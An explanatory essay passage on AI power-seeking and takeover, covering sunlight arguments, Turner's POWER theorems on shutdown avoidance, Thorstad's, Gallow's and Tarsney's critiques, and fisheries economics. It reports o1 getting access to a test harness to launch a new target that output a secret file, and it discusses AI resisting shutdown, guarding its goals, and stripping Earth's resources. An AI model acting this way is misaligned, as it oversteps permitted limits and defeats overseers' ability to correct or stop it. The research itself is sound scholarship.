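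In a reply to Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he thought this motive was plausible for a weak AI and negligible for a strong one. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman added in the same discussion that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with what human bodies already use. If they are right, conflict is most dangerous while an AI is still weak enough for people to threaten it. Christiano thought war between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days could then decide who got most of the resources.

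### Whether a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight

In the model, regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, so nothing the agent does elsewhere can harm the human region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real regions are not this independent. Sunlight is the most important example. An AI could kill everyone on Earth without touching the planet by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and leaving no gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

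The gap needed to let sunlight reach Earth would be very small. A planet of radius r at a distance d from its star receives a share r²/(4d²) of the star's light. For Earth, r is 6.4 million metres and d is 150 billion metres, so the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. The figure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (2024; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). He was responding to people who favour rapid AI development and argue, as Tipler did, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

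Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77.18. That is the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault can easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, so it would leave one only if it cared about something on Earth. If it did care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, a few millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

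The argument assumes that some superintelligence will want all the sunlight, rather than stop at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect this. A company whose AI was content with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another AI. Training on ever harder problems also produces systems that don't give up easily. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model found that the computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It got access to the system that ran the test and started a new copy of the target, set up to output the secret file. This is good evidence of persistence, but it isn't evidence of an unlimited appetite for resources, because the task was bounded and more computers would not have helped once the model had the file.

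One can accept nearly everything in the essay and still question whether an AI would care so little about humans. This is the best-known reply, and Christiano had made it the year before in his response to Soares. He estimated that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Because the gain is so small, he argued, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI did it. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on honouring gods they don't believe in.

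Theorem 3 helps show what this disagreement is about. Let one unit be the sunlight that falls on Earth, so the Sun's whole output is about 2.2 billion units. Suppose an agent controls W units, including Earth's, and must decide whether to keep Earth's unit for itself. The unit adds 1 to a linear utility and about 1/W to a logarithmic one. The agent keeps the unit if this gain exceeds Δ, the value it places on Earth's survival.

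Suppose a linear agent and a logarithmic agent each control 1,000 units of resources, and each would give up at most a thousandth of a unit to save Earth. Δ is then 0.001 for the linear agent and one millionth for the logarithmic one. Saving Earth takes a whole unit, so neither agent saves it. If each controlled the Sun's entire output instead, the linear agent would still give up only a thousandth of a unit, and Earth would lose its sunlight. The logarithmic agent would give up as much as a millionth of its resources, which is now about 2,200 units, so it would leave Earth its sunlight, as it would with anything more than about a million units.

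Abundance elsewhere therefore protects Earth only from an agent that has both diminishing returns and at least some concern for what lives here. The same level of concern would not stop a linear agent from taking Earth's resources, however large the universe is. An agent with diminishing returns but no concern (Δ = 0) would also take them, since it will take a unit for any gain at all.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised the same issue, objecting that a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy, and that an AI might care slightly about Earth and still prefer the galaxy. The reader compared this to someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than giving 1% of the pantry to apples. Greenblatt replied that the argument did not assume diminishing returns, only that an AI might be willing to spend some tiny fraction of its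 resources on humans however rich it became. The reader thought this described some human behaviour well, but not typical agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Greenblatt also pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. If an AI had a scruple like this, the regional model could not represent it properly, because the agent in the model cares only about how matter ends up arranged and not about whether somebody was already using it.

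Soares doubts that an AI is likely to care about humans even a little, because he thinks making such concern last as the AI grows more capable is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that AIs may well end up with slightly human-like preferences, but argues that most such preferences would not give humanity even a slightly nice future. An AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time may do so for reasons unrelated to wanting people to flourish.

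In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the writer Gwern made a related objection. Arnault gives large sums to charity, but that does not mean he will give any to you, and humans would be only one of countless things a superintelligence could spend a small part of its wealth on. Others replied that humans would not be a random applicant, since they already exist and created the AI. One reader suggested a comparison in which Arnault takes over your small company and makes a fortune from it, and you ask to keep the $77 a year you used to live on. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers some support for this more hopeful view, suggesting that training on human writing might give AIs roughly the attitude that people would have towards a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which most of us would not want to wipe out.

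An AI with a very weak preference for human survival might also save people without saving much else. It could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, but that keeping humans only as digital copies might take closer to a trillionth. Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, and the chance that they would have such a motive and it would be enough at about 70%. These are rough guesses about AIs that have already seized power, and they cover only deaths from industrial expansion, not deaths in the takeover itself. Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic on further reflection.

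### Thorstad's objections to the regional model

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the regional model adds little to the case for existential risk. Theorems 1 and 2 apply to agents that are indifferent to the human region, and it was already obvious that such agents would treat humans badly. Thorstad compares them to a coffee drinker who cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds some up every morning. The argument from instrumental convergence was meant to cover a wide range of agents, including ones that care about people.

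This seems fair to Theorem 1, but it understates how well Theorem 2 answers Tipler. He claimed only that AIs would not need to care about humans, and Theorem 2 specifies when that is false.

Theorem 3 does cover agents that care about the region, and Thorstad's objection here is about how much they would take. Governments move resources between regions all the time, so it is neither surprising nor alarming that an agent would sometimes do the same. The theorems do not establish that agents are likely to face trades that would permanently disempower humanity, or to consider such trades worthwhile. They show only that the agent takes something from the region, and a single solar panel in an empty desert would count. In the Bit Universe, the agent does take nearly everything, but that model assumes energy is scarce.

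Thorstad also asks where the weights come from. In the Bit Universe the agent gives the human region whatever weight the modeller chooses, and human designers would presumably choose a large one. The agent would then move resources into the human region from less favoured places. This is consistent with the four-bit example, where the region is safe once w is above 0.5, but only because its bits are already ones, as the agent prefers. If people preferred an alternating pattern of zeros and ones, an agent that gave their region great weight would spend its energy overwriting the pattern. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect something like this in reality, because human preferences are complicated and unlikely to match the agent's. Thorstad replies that this claim is important but that nothing in the model supports it.

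Another objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. Thorstad suggests that designers could make the agent averse to risk or cap its utility. They could also have it estimate the probability that humans would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and ignore any action for which this probability was too low. Each of these would change what the agent does in the model, but Zhang and colleagues' only partial success in instilling risk aversion suggests that they may not be easy to achieve through training.

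Thorstad finds it odd that an agent clever enough to overpower humanity would have values so crude that it either doesn't understand why stripping an inhabited region would be wrong or isn't inclined to act on that understanding. Benson-Tilsen and Soares limit their result to agents that maximize a utility function, and do not claim that every powerful AI would be like this. They recommend either not building such agents or giving them goals that properly account for the places where people live. They also note that the agent in their model knows the consequences of everything it does, so the model cannot be used to predict when a real system, with limited knowledge and computing power, would start behaving this way.

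## Power-seeking theorems when losses can be undone

In the regional model, an agent's behaviour depends on whether it can find what it needs elsewhere. Whether the agent can later recover what it passes up now can also matter. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Resources do not appear in the theorems, but the theorems are relevant to scarcity because some resources grow back and others are lost for good.

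### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it in a Markov decision process. For a state s and discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, and V(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent with that reward function can expect starting from s. The average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per step, so that patient agents do not score higher just because they add up more rewards.

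Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In a state that the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, it receives the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it will choose the state with the higher reward. The higher of the two rewards averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

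The paper's example also includes a case between these. From one state, the agent can stay put or visit a second state, but it cannot stay in the second, so it can be there at most every other step. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, which is lower than it would be if the agent could stay in the second state.

More generally, if the agent can reach n states in one step and stay in any of them, POWER is n/(n + 1). A second such state adds 1/6 to POWER, while an eleventh adds 1/132. Extra options therefore have diminishing returns, as extra units of a resource do for many goals.

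### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. For example, if the agent values only shutdown, shutdown has the most POWER. To get more general results, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all its permutations, which are the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

Suppose an agent chooses one of three states, including shutdown, and stays there forever. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and another state gets it in the other four. The count would be the same for any three different rewards. In the paper's sense, a claim holds for most reward functions if, for any starting rewards, it is true under at least as many permutations of them as it is false.

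Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, A and B. Suppose the futures open to the agent after A include a copy of those open to it after B, meaning the same pattern of possible movements through different states. Then for most reward functions A leads to at least as much POWER as B, and A is optimal at least as often. Both results hold at every discount factor, but the POWER result requires that the agent cannot return to its starting point after B, and the optimality result requires that A and B are the only ways from that point into the states they lead to.

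Theorem 6.13 is about agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such an agent eventually settles into a lasting pattern, either staying in one state or moving among several. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another set, and the patterns being compared share no states with the remaining alternatives, the agent tends to end up in the larger set.

It follows (Corollary 6.14) that the agent tends not to stay forever in any particular state if it has other lasting options. Since models usually represent shutdown as a state with no way out, most reward functions lead such an agent to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, if going left means being killed by a ghost, most reward functions favour going another way, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

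These last two results concern where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. A robot may cross the centre of a room even if few reward functions would have it stand there forever. Predicting a particular choice requires that each action lead to lasting outcomes that the other rules out. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

### A store with one tool or a thousand

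None of these results includes the quantity of a resource. In a Markov decision process, a resource matters only if it affects which states the agent can reach.

Suppose a robot has access to a tool store. It can be without a tool, holding one or using one, and it can stay in any of these states indefinitely. Picking up a tool takes one step, and starting to use it takes another. Each state again has a random reward between 0 and 1. The table shows the robot's POWER.

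| | Holding a tool, any γ | Without a tool, γ = 0.5 | Without a tool, γ = 0.9 | Without a tool, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store always open | 0.75 | 0.698 | 0.738 | 0.749 |
| Store closed for good | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robot that is holding a tool can reach any of the three states in one step, and the best of three random rewards averages 3/4. A robot without a tool can reach the same states while the store is open, but it needs two steps to start using a tool. This delay makes almost no difference to a patient robot. Once the store has closed, a robot without a tool can reach only one state, and patience does not help.

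The figures are the same whether the store holds one tool or a thousand, as long as the robot can use only one. The robot has less reason to hurry when a store with one tool never closes than when a store with a thousand closes tonight. A larger stock would matter if it made new states possible, such as using five tools at once. Even then, the robot would need to secure the tools now only if it might not be able to get them later.

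Keeping options open can also mean leaving things alone. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase would permanently reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to break it immediately.

### How much a recoverable loss can matter

Proposition 5.5 limits how much POWER can differ between two states when the agent can move back and forth between them. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can get both from s to s′ and from s′ back to s, each in one step with certainty. Then

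|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and at most 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

To see why, suppose s has more POWER than s′. An agent in s′ can move to s, get a reward of at least b for that step, and then do whatever it would have done from s. This means that

POWER(s′, γ) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ × POWER(s, γ).

Rearranging shows that the difference in POWER is at most (1 − γ) × (POWER(s, γ) − b). Since POWER cannot exceed the highest possible reward, c, the difference is at most (1 − γ) × (c − b).

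The same reasoning works for losses that take longer to undo. If the agent can get from either state to the other in at most k steps, each certain to succeed, applying the inequality k times gives a limit of (c − b)(1 − γᵏ). The table shows this limit for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Steps needed to recover | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
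| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.095 |

The actual difference can be much smaller than the limit. In the tool store that never closes, it is only 0.012 when γ is 0.9. But the table shows that the limit is useful only if recovery is quick relative to the agent's patience. If a loss takes 100 steps to undo, the limit is almost uninformative for an agent with γ = 0.9, but it guarantees a fairly small difference for an agent with γ = 0.999.

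Turner (2022) proved in the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that at γ = 1, POWER is the same in every state if every state can reach every other. An agent that cares only about its average reward over unlimited time loses nothing by spending a million steps on the way to its preferred state. Its first attempt to get there can fail, as long as it always has some chance of arriving, because it can keep trying until it does.

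A related result in the dissertation is that, at γ = 1, a state s′ cannot have more POWER than s if an agent in s can be sure of reaching s′. The agent therefore can't increase its POWER by acquiring a resource it was already sure it could acquire. For example, a penniless agent that is sure it can earn a fortune has at least as much POWER as it will have once it is rich. If the environment is also deterministic, then the agent's POWER can only stay the same or fall, and it falls when the agent loses access to a lasting option that it would have chosen for some possible goal.

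### When losses become permanent

A patient agent therefore has little general reason to hurry to take a resource that always grows back. But POWER is an average over many goals, and each agent acts on its own goal. In the tool store that never closes, about a third of very patient robots with random rewards prefer to be without a tool. The other two thirds take one because they prefer holding or using it, even though they could always take one later.

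A robot would risk more to get a tool now if the store were about to close. Suppose a robot with discount factor γ = 0.99 gets a reward only while using a tool. If it can try again one step later, missing its chance now reduces its expected value by 1%, so it should accept at most a 1% risk of being destroyed to avoid the delay. If this is its last chance, missing it leaves the robot with no reward, so it should accept almost any risk.

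A resource that normally regenerates can run out for good if the agent uses up the stock it regrows from. Even a small chance of permanent loss matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tool store closes for good before the robot can get there. At γ = 1, the robot's POWER is 0.7475 without a tool, compared with 0.75 if it already has one. The difference is small, but unlike the reduction in POWER from a delay, it does not disappear as γ approaches 1.

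Shutdown counts as a permanent loss in the theorems because the agent cannot leave that state in the model. If an agent with γ = 0.99 were instead paused and certain to return to its previous state within ten steps, the pause would reduce its POWER by at most 0.096. This assumes that the agent's goal stays the same, since a restart with a new goal could be as bad for the old goal as permanent shutdown.

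Losses can also become permanent through lock-in. For instance, if a rival takes lasting control of a well and locks an agent out, the agent loses the water even if it is plentiful and replenishes itself.

An agent can undo a loss only if it knows how, but POWER assumes an agent that always chooses optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can give odd results. Some policy would have their reader pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore suggest a version of POWER based on the policies an agent knows. Their example has five possible final states, and the agent can reach two of them only by finding the right action among an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, POWER at γ = 1 is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 for one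 that knows how to reach all five. By this measure, losing a forest is permanent for an agent that does not know how to plant trees, even if the forest could be replanted.

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The reversibility results suggest that this needs qualifying, because greater patience makes recoverable losses less important. The conjecture is most plausible when an agent that fails to take a resource now may never get another chance.

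The paper also shows that an action leading to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one example, going north leads to a state with POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with POWER of 2/3. Going north keeps three lasting outcomes available, but two of these are easier to reach by going north-east. With random rewards, the best outcome is one of those two in two thirds of cases, and going north is then a detour. Gathering an all-purpose resource could be a similar detour for an agent that already has what its goal requires.

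### Thorstad's Dreamland

David Thorstad criticizes the theorems again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems support the wrong claim. If AI systems resist shutdown, it may be hard to stop one that is trying to take power from humanity, but this does not show that an AI would try in the first place.

Thorstad considers two ways to fill this gap. The first is to argue that an agent needs as many resources as possible to keep its options open. He replies that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and that disempowering humanity could itself close off options. The second is to argue that seeking POWER means seeking power in the dangerous sense. But an agent has high POWER if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save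 the whales.

The objection seems right about catastrophe, but avoiding shutdown would sometimes give an agent a reason to take resources. Suppose people can shut it down permanently by cutting off its electricity, and it can prevent this only by securing its own generator. The generator is then useful for almost any goal that shutdown would frustrate. If the agent could safely wait until it needed a generator, it would have much less reason to take one early. It would not need to disempower humanity in either case.

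Thorstad also argues that the threat might be easy to remove. He imagines offering an agent Dreamland, a large network of states that it can move freely among but never leave. The states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Proposition 6.9 implies that most reward functions favour going there. With 100 states and independent random rewards, POWER in Dreamland is 100/101, or about 0.99, compared with the 2/3 available in the original paper's example.

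If real agents favored options simply because they led to more states, people could make them harmless by directing them to Dreamland. More plausibly, an intelligent agent would realize that one way of counting sheep is much like another. The number of states is then a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also undermines the argument that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only one state among many.

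The disagreement is largely about whether an agent values different states differently. If it gives all 100 states in Dreamland the same random reward, POWER there falls from 0.99 to 1/2, the same as for shutdown. Abundant resources raise a similar problem. An agent with up to 1,000 coins has many more possible states than one with up to ten, but if it has no use for more than ten, the additional states are all alike to it. Counting them as separate options would wrongly make the extra coins seem valuable.

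Thorstad also questions whether permuting an agent's values shows anything about how real agents behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if these values were swapped, but that does not mean he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more permutations in which he would commit a crime, but does not make him much more likely to commit one. Likewise, having more things it could take does not by itself make an AI more likely to take any of them.

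Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that some permutations are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they warn that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems are most informative about an agent whose goals are almost entirely unknown, and do not show how likely training is to produce each possible goal.

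### Which choices random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Some tendencies appear when there are more actions or a series of choices. The agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance or allow it more choices later, and in many simple cases it is more likely to preserve its current desires. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

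One reason is that he allows the agent to care about how an outcome comes about. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would not stop to gather resources, because that would delay the milk. Like Levinstein and Rushing, he points out that an agent may not pursue something useful if getting it would take too long.

Keeping choices open can even be a reason not to take something. In the example Take or Wait, an agent sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes, the agent must take the last if it has refused the others, and its desires for them are random and independent. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits on the first day nine times out of ten. This result depends on taking a prize being irreversible. If the agent could exchange its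 prize for any later one, it could take the first without giving up the others.

The tendency can also lead to reckless behaviour. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Since playing is the only way to get more choices, randomly chosen desires are more likely to favour playing the first round. This prediction is strange for a reason similar to the problem with Dreamland. The model treats surviving one round and surviving two as separate outcomes that the agent may value very differently, whereas a real agent might care only about being alive.

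The tendency to preserve desires is more relevant to shutdown. An agent that expects people to change its goals during a pause may have reason to resist the pause, even if it is certain to be switched on again. But Gallow warns against treating a slightly more likely choice as a likely one. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

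### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In situation A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. In situation B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

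If only one of the ten outcomes is bad for an agent, it can guarantee a good outcome in A but has only an 11/12 chance of one in B. If only one outcome is good, the agent has a 1/9 chance of getting it in A and a 1/4 chance in B. Which situation is better depends on the agent's goal. The value of a resource also depends on the goal, because some resources are useful mainly for preventing disasters and others for making a particular success more likely.

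This problem disappears for an agent with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no situation can offer it higher expected utility than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to the behaviour of an AI with a realistic chance of gaining such power than to that of an AI with many powerful rivals. Seeking power among such rivals is risky and can rule out other things the AI might want, such as a quiet life.

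An agent may not be tempted by even near-absolute power if it already has very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal. Suppose success has utility 1, failure has utility 0, and the agent expects utility v if it does not try. It should try only if its chance of success is greater than v. An agent with a modest goal and a secure supply of everything it needs might have v = 0.99 and so need more than a 99% chance, while an agent with v = 0.2 would need only a little over 20%. Abundance can therefore make an agent less likely to seek power, but only if it brings the agent close to the best outcome it can imagine.

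This calculation assumes that the agent loses everything if its attempt fails. If it could recover and still expect v, it would have reason to try no matter how small its chance of success. Being able to undo losses gives an agent less reason to secure resources early, but can also make it more willing to gamble on gaining power.

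## Resources that grow back

Acquiring a fishing lake can mean catching the fish or controlling who catches them. The difference matters a great deal for a resource that regenerates, because each fish caught today leaves fewer to breed. An agent's strong reason to control the lake can therefore also be a reason to leave many of the fish in it. The difference hardly matters for a coal seam, because the only point of controlling the seam is to dig up the coal.

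### What a sole owner leaves in the lake

Economists usually assume that a renewable stock follows logistic growth. A stock of size x grows each year by

F(x) = rx(1 − x/K).

Here K is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unharvested stock stops growing, and r is the yearly growth rate of a stock so small that crowding has no effect. In a lake with K = 100 and r = 0.1, a stock of one unit grows by almost 10% a year, and a stock of 100 does not grow. Growth is fastest at a stock of 50, which adds 2.5 units a year. The stock stays the same size if the annual catch equals the growth.

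Colin Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, asked how an owner who wants the largest discounted profit should harvest such a stock. The simplest case is a sole owner who can harvest at no cost and values every unit equally. Leaving one more unit in the lake means going without it this year. Next year the owner can take that unit and the extra growth it has produced, F′(x). Because next year's catch has weight γ, leaving the unit is better if γ(1 + F′(x)) is above 1, and taking it is better if this is below 1. The owner therefore aims for the stock at which

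F′(x) = δ, where δ = 1/γ − 1.

The discount rate δ is 0.02 when γ is about 0.98. For logistic growth, F′(x) is r(1 − 2x/K), so the best stock is (K/2)(1 − δ/r). In the lake, this is 50 × 0.8, or 40.

With a stock of 40 units, the lake yields 2.4 units a year. To this owner, that permanent income is worth 2.4/0.02 = 120, while catching all 40 at once would be worth only 40. If the lake starts full, the owner should catch 60 units immediately and 2.4 a year from then on, for a total value of 180. Emptying the lake would be worth 100. Keeping 50 units would give the largest yearly catch but a total value of only 175.

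This owner has a linear goal, so it would take every free unit of a resource that did not grow back. Here it leaves 40 units in the lake, although more fish would still serve its goal and it does not value the fish for their own sake. Even so, it removes 60% of the natural stock.

The owner has most reason to hold back when fish are scarcest. If only one unit remains, the best plan is to leave it alone for about 42 years, until the stock reaches 40, and then take 2.4 a year. That plan is worth about 52 today, compared with 1 for catching the last unit. *New insights from the canonical fisheries model* (Nævdal and Skonhoft, 2018) proves a similar result for an owner who gains less from each additional fish in a year's catch. If r exceeds δ and the first fish of the year has finite value, the owner catches nothing when the stock is below a certain level, because the value of leaving one more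 fish in the water grows without limit as the stock approaches zero.

The next table shows how the result depends on the speed of regrowth, with K still at 100 and δ at 0.02.

| Growth rate r | Stock the owner keeps | Yearly catch | Value of that catch forever | Value of catching the kept stock at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 0.75 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 2.4 | 120 | 40 |
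| 0.4 | 47.5 | 10 | 499 | 47.5 |

When the regrowth rate r rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the owner keeps only 7.5 more units in the lake, but the yearly catch is worth about four times as much. Faster regrowth therefore gives the owner less reason to strip the lake and more reason to control it.

### When the owner empties it anyway

In the first row of the table, the owner keeps nothing because δ exceeds r. Even the last fish would multiply too slowly to make up for the wait. With r at 0.1, any owner whose γ is below about 0.91 keeps nothing. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that the size of the stock also matters if the benefit of a harvest is not proportional to the size of the harvest. Then an owner with δ above r should exhaust a small stock but not a large one.

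The discount rate can also represent what the owner could earn elsewhere. Suppose an AI is extremely patient but can turn any resource into machines that grow in number by 20% a year. A unit of fish turned into machines becomes 1.2 units next year, while a unit left in the lake becomes at most 1.1, so the AI does better to convert the whole lake. Regrowth gives a resource little protection while an agent is expanding quickly, unless the resource grows even faster.

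Clark warned in an article in *Science*, also from 1973, that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation", according to the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007). Economists had mostly blamed overfishing on competition, but Clark showed that an owner with no competitors could also have an incentive to overfish.

Harvesting costs make extermination less attractive. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, analyse a fishery in which fish become more expensive to catch as they become rarer. If p is the price of a unit and c(x) is the cost of catching one from a stock of x, the owner aims for the stock at which

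F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ.

The additional term is positive because c(x) falls as the stock grows. Each fish left in the lake also makes the others cheaper to catch. For example, let the price be 1 and the cost 10/x, so that a unit costs 0.1 to catch in a full lake and 1 when ten units remain. The owner then keeps 47 units instead of 40. No owner, however impatient, takes the stock below ten, because the next unit would cost more to catch than it is worth. If catching fish costs twice as much, the owner keeps 54 units.

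In this last case the owner keeps more than the 50 units that would give the largest yearly catch. *Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007) found the same pattern in four real fisheries, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy. Contrary to Clark, it argued that fishing a stock to extinction would never be profitable, because profits turn negative long before the fish run out.

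That argument depends on rare fish being expensive to catch. In Nævdal and Skonhoft's model, the fish swim in schools, and the cost of a catch doesn't depend on how many fish there are. A highly capable AI might also need little effort to collect even rare resources, and Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition assumes that the effort will keep falling. Equipment an agent already owns has a similar effect. Clark and colleagues show that an owner who has bought boats and cannot resell them should fish the stock down further than one who can, because the price of the boats no longer affects the decision.

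### Sharing the lake

So far, the owner could be sure of catching later whatever it left in the lake. Suppose instead that n equal harvesters fish there and expect to divide next year's stock evenly. If one of them leaves a unit when the stock is low, the unit grows to 1 + r, and that harvester gets one nth of it. In exchange for one unit now, it receives

γ(1 + r)/n.

With δ at 0.02 and r at 0.1, this is 1.08 for a sole harvester, 0.54 for each of two and 0.09 for each of twelve. A single rival is therefore enough to make restraint unprofitable. Having eleven rivals has the same effect on this choice as being twelve times less patient. With twelve harvesters, leaving the unit would be worthwhile only if the stock grew more than twelvefold in a year.

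The economist H. Scott Gordon analysed this problem for fisheries in 1954, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin made it famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons". In Hardin's example, herdsmen share a pasture. Each gets the full benefit of adding an animal to his herd, but all of them share the harm from overgrazing, so they keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Karpoff (2021) argues that Hardin misunderstood the cause. Hardin blamed free choice in a world with limited capacity and recommended coercion, whereas Gordon and other economists had focused on property rights.

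The lake supports Karpoff's emphasis. In Gordon's account, boats keep joining an open fishery as long as it is profitable. If catching a unit costs 10/x when x units remain, this continues until only ten are left, while a sole owner would keep 47 in the same lake, with the same capacity. Eide (2011), in *Maximizing the Present Value of Resource Rent in a Gordon-Schaefer Model*, points out that open access leads to the same stock as a sole owner with an infinitely high discount rate.

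Real communities often avoid this outcome. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarizes the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can preserve shared resources through monitoring, graduated sanctions (penalties that start small and increase for repeat offenders) and rules at several levels.

Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat on a harvesting agreement. Suppose twelve harvesters can fish at no cost, and agree to keep the stock at 40 units and take 0.2 units each per year. A share in this agreement is worth 10 units to each of them. If one harvester could secretly catch all 40 units, it would gain by doing so even if it could never fish again. But if the others can detect and exclude it before it has taken 10 units, it does better by keeping the agreement.

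Without monitoring, the agreement could survive only among a few very patient harvesters. With three harvesters, each share is worth 40, the same as the entire stock, so with more than three, each would prefer to empty the lake. Twelve harvesters would keep the agreement only if their discount rate were below 0.5% a year.

Rivals also make control valuable. An agent alone at the lake can get the full 120 units without building a fence. One of twelve harvesters scrambling for 40 units can expect only about 3.3, so excluding the other eleven would be worth almost 117 to it. If the fish did not grow back, exclusion would be worth only about 37. Even a member of a working agreement, with a share of 10, would gain 110 by taking over the whole lake.

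The reversibility bound implies that a patient agent would have less reason to hurry if it could always regain the resource later. But the fish can grow back only if some remain, and any of the rivals could catch the last ones.

### The apple game

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies harvesters that have to learn all this by trial and error. In its main experiments, twelve agents move around a grid collecting apples. The chance that an apple reappears in an empty spot depends on how many apples are within two squares of it.

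| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

If the agents pick every apple in an area, nothing grows there again until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it and learns independently, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The agents cannot negotiate.

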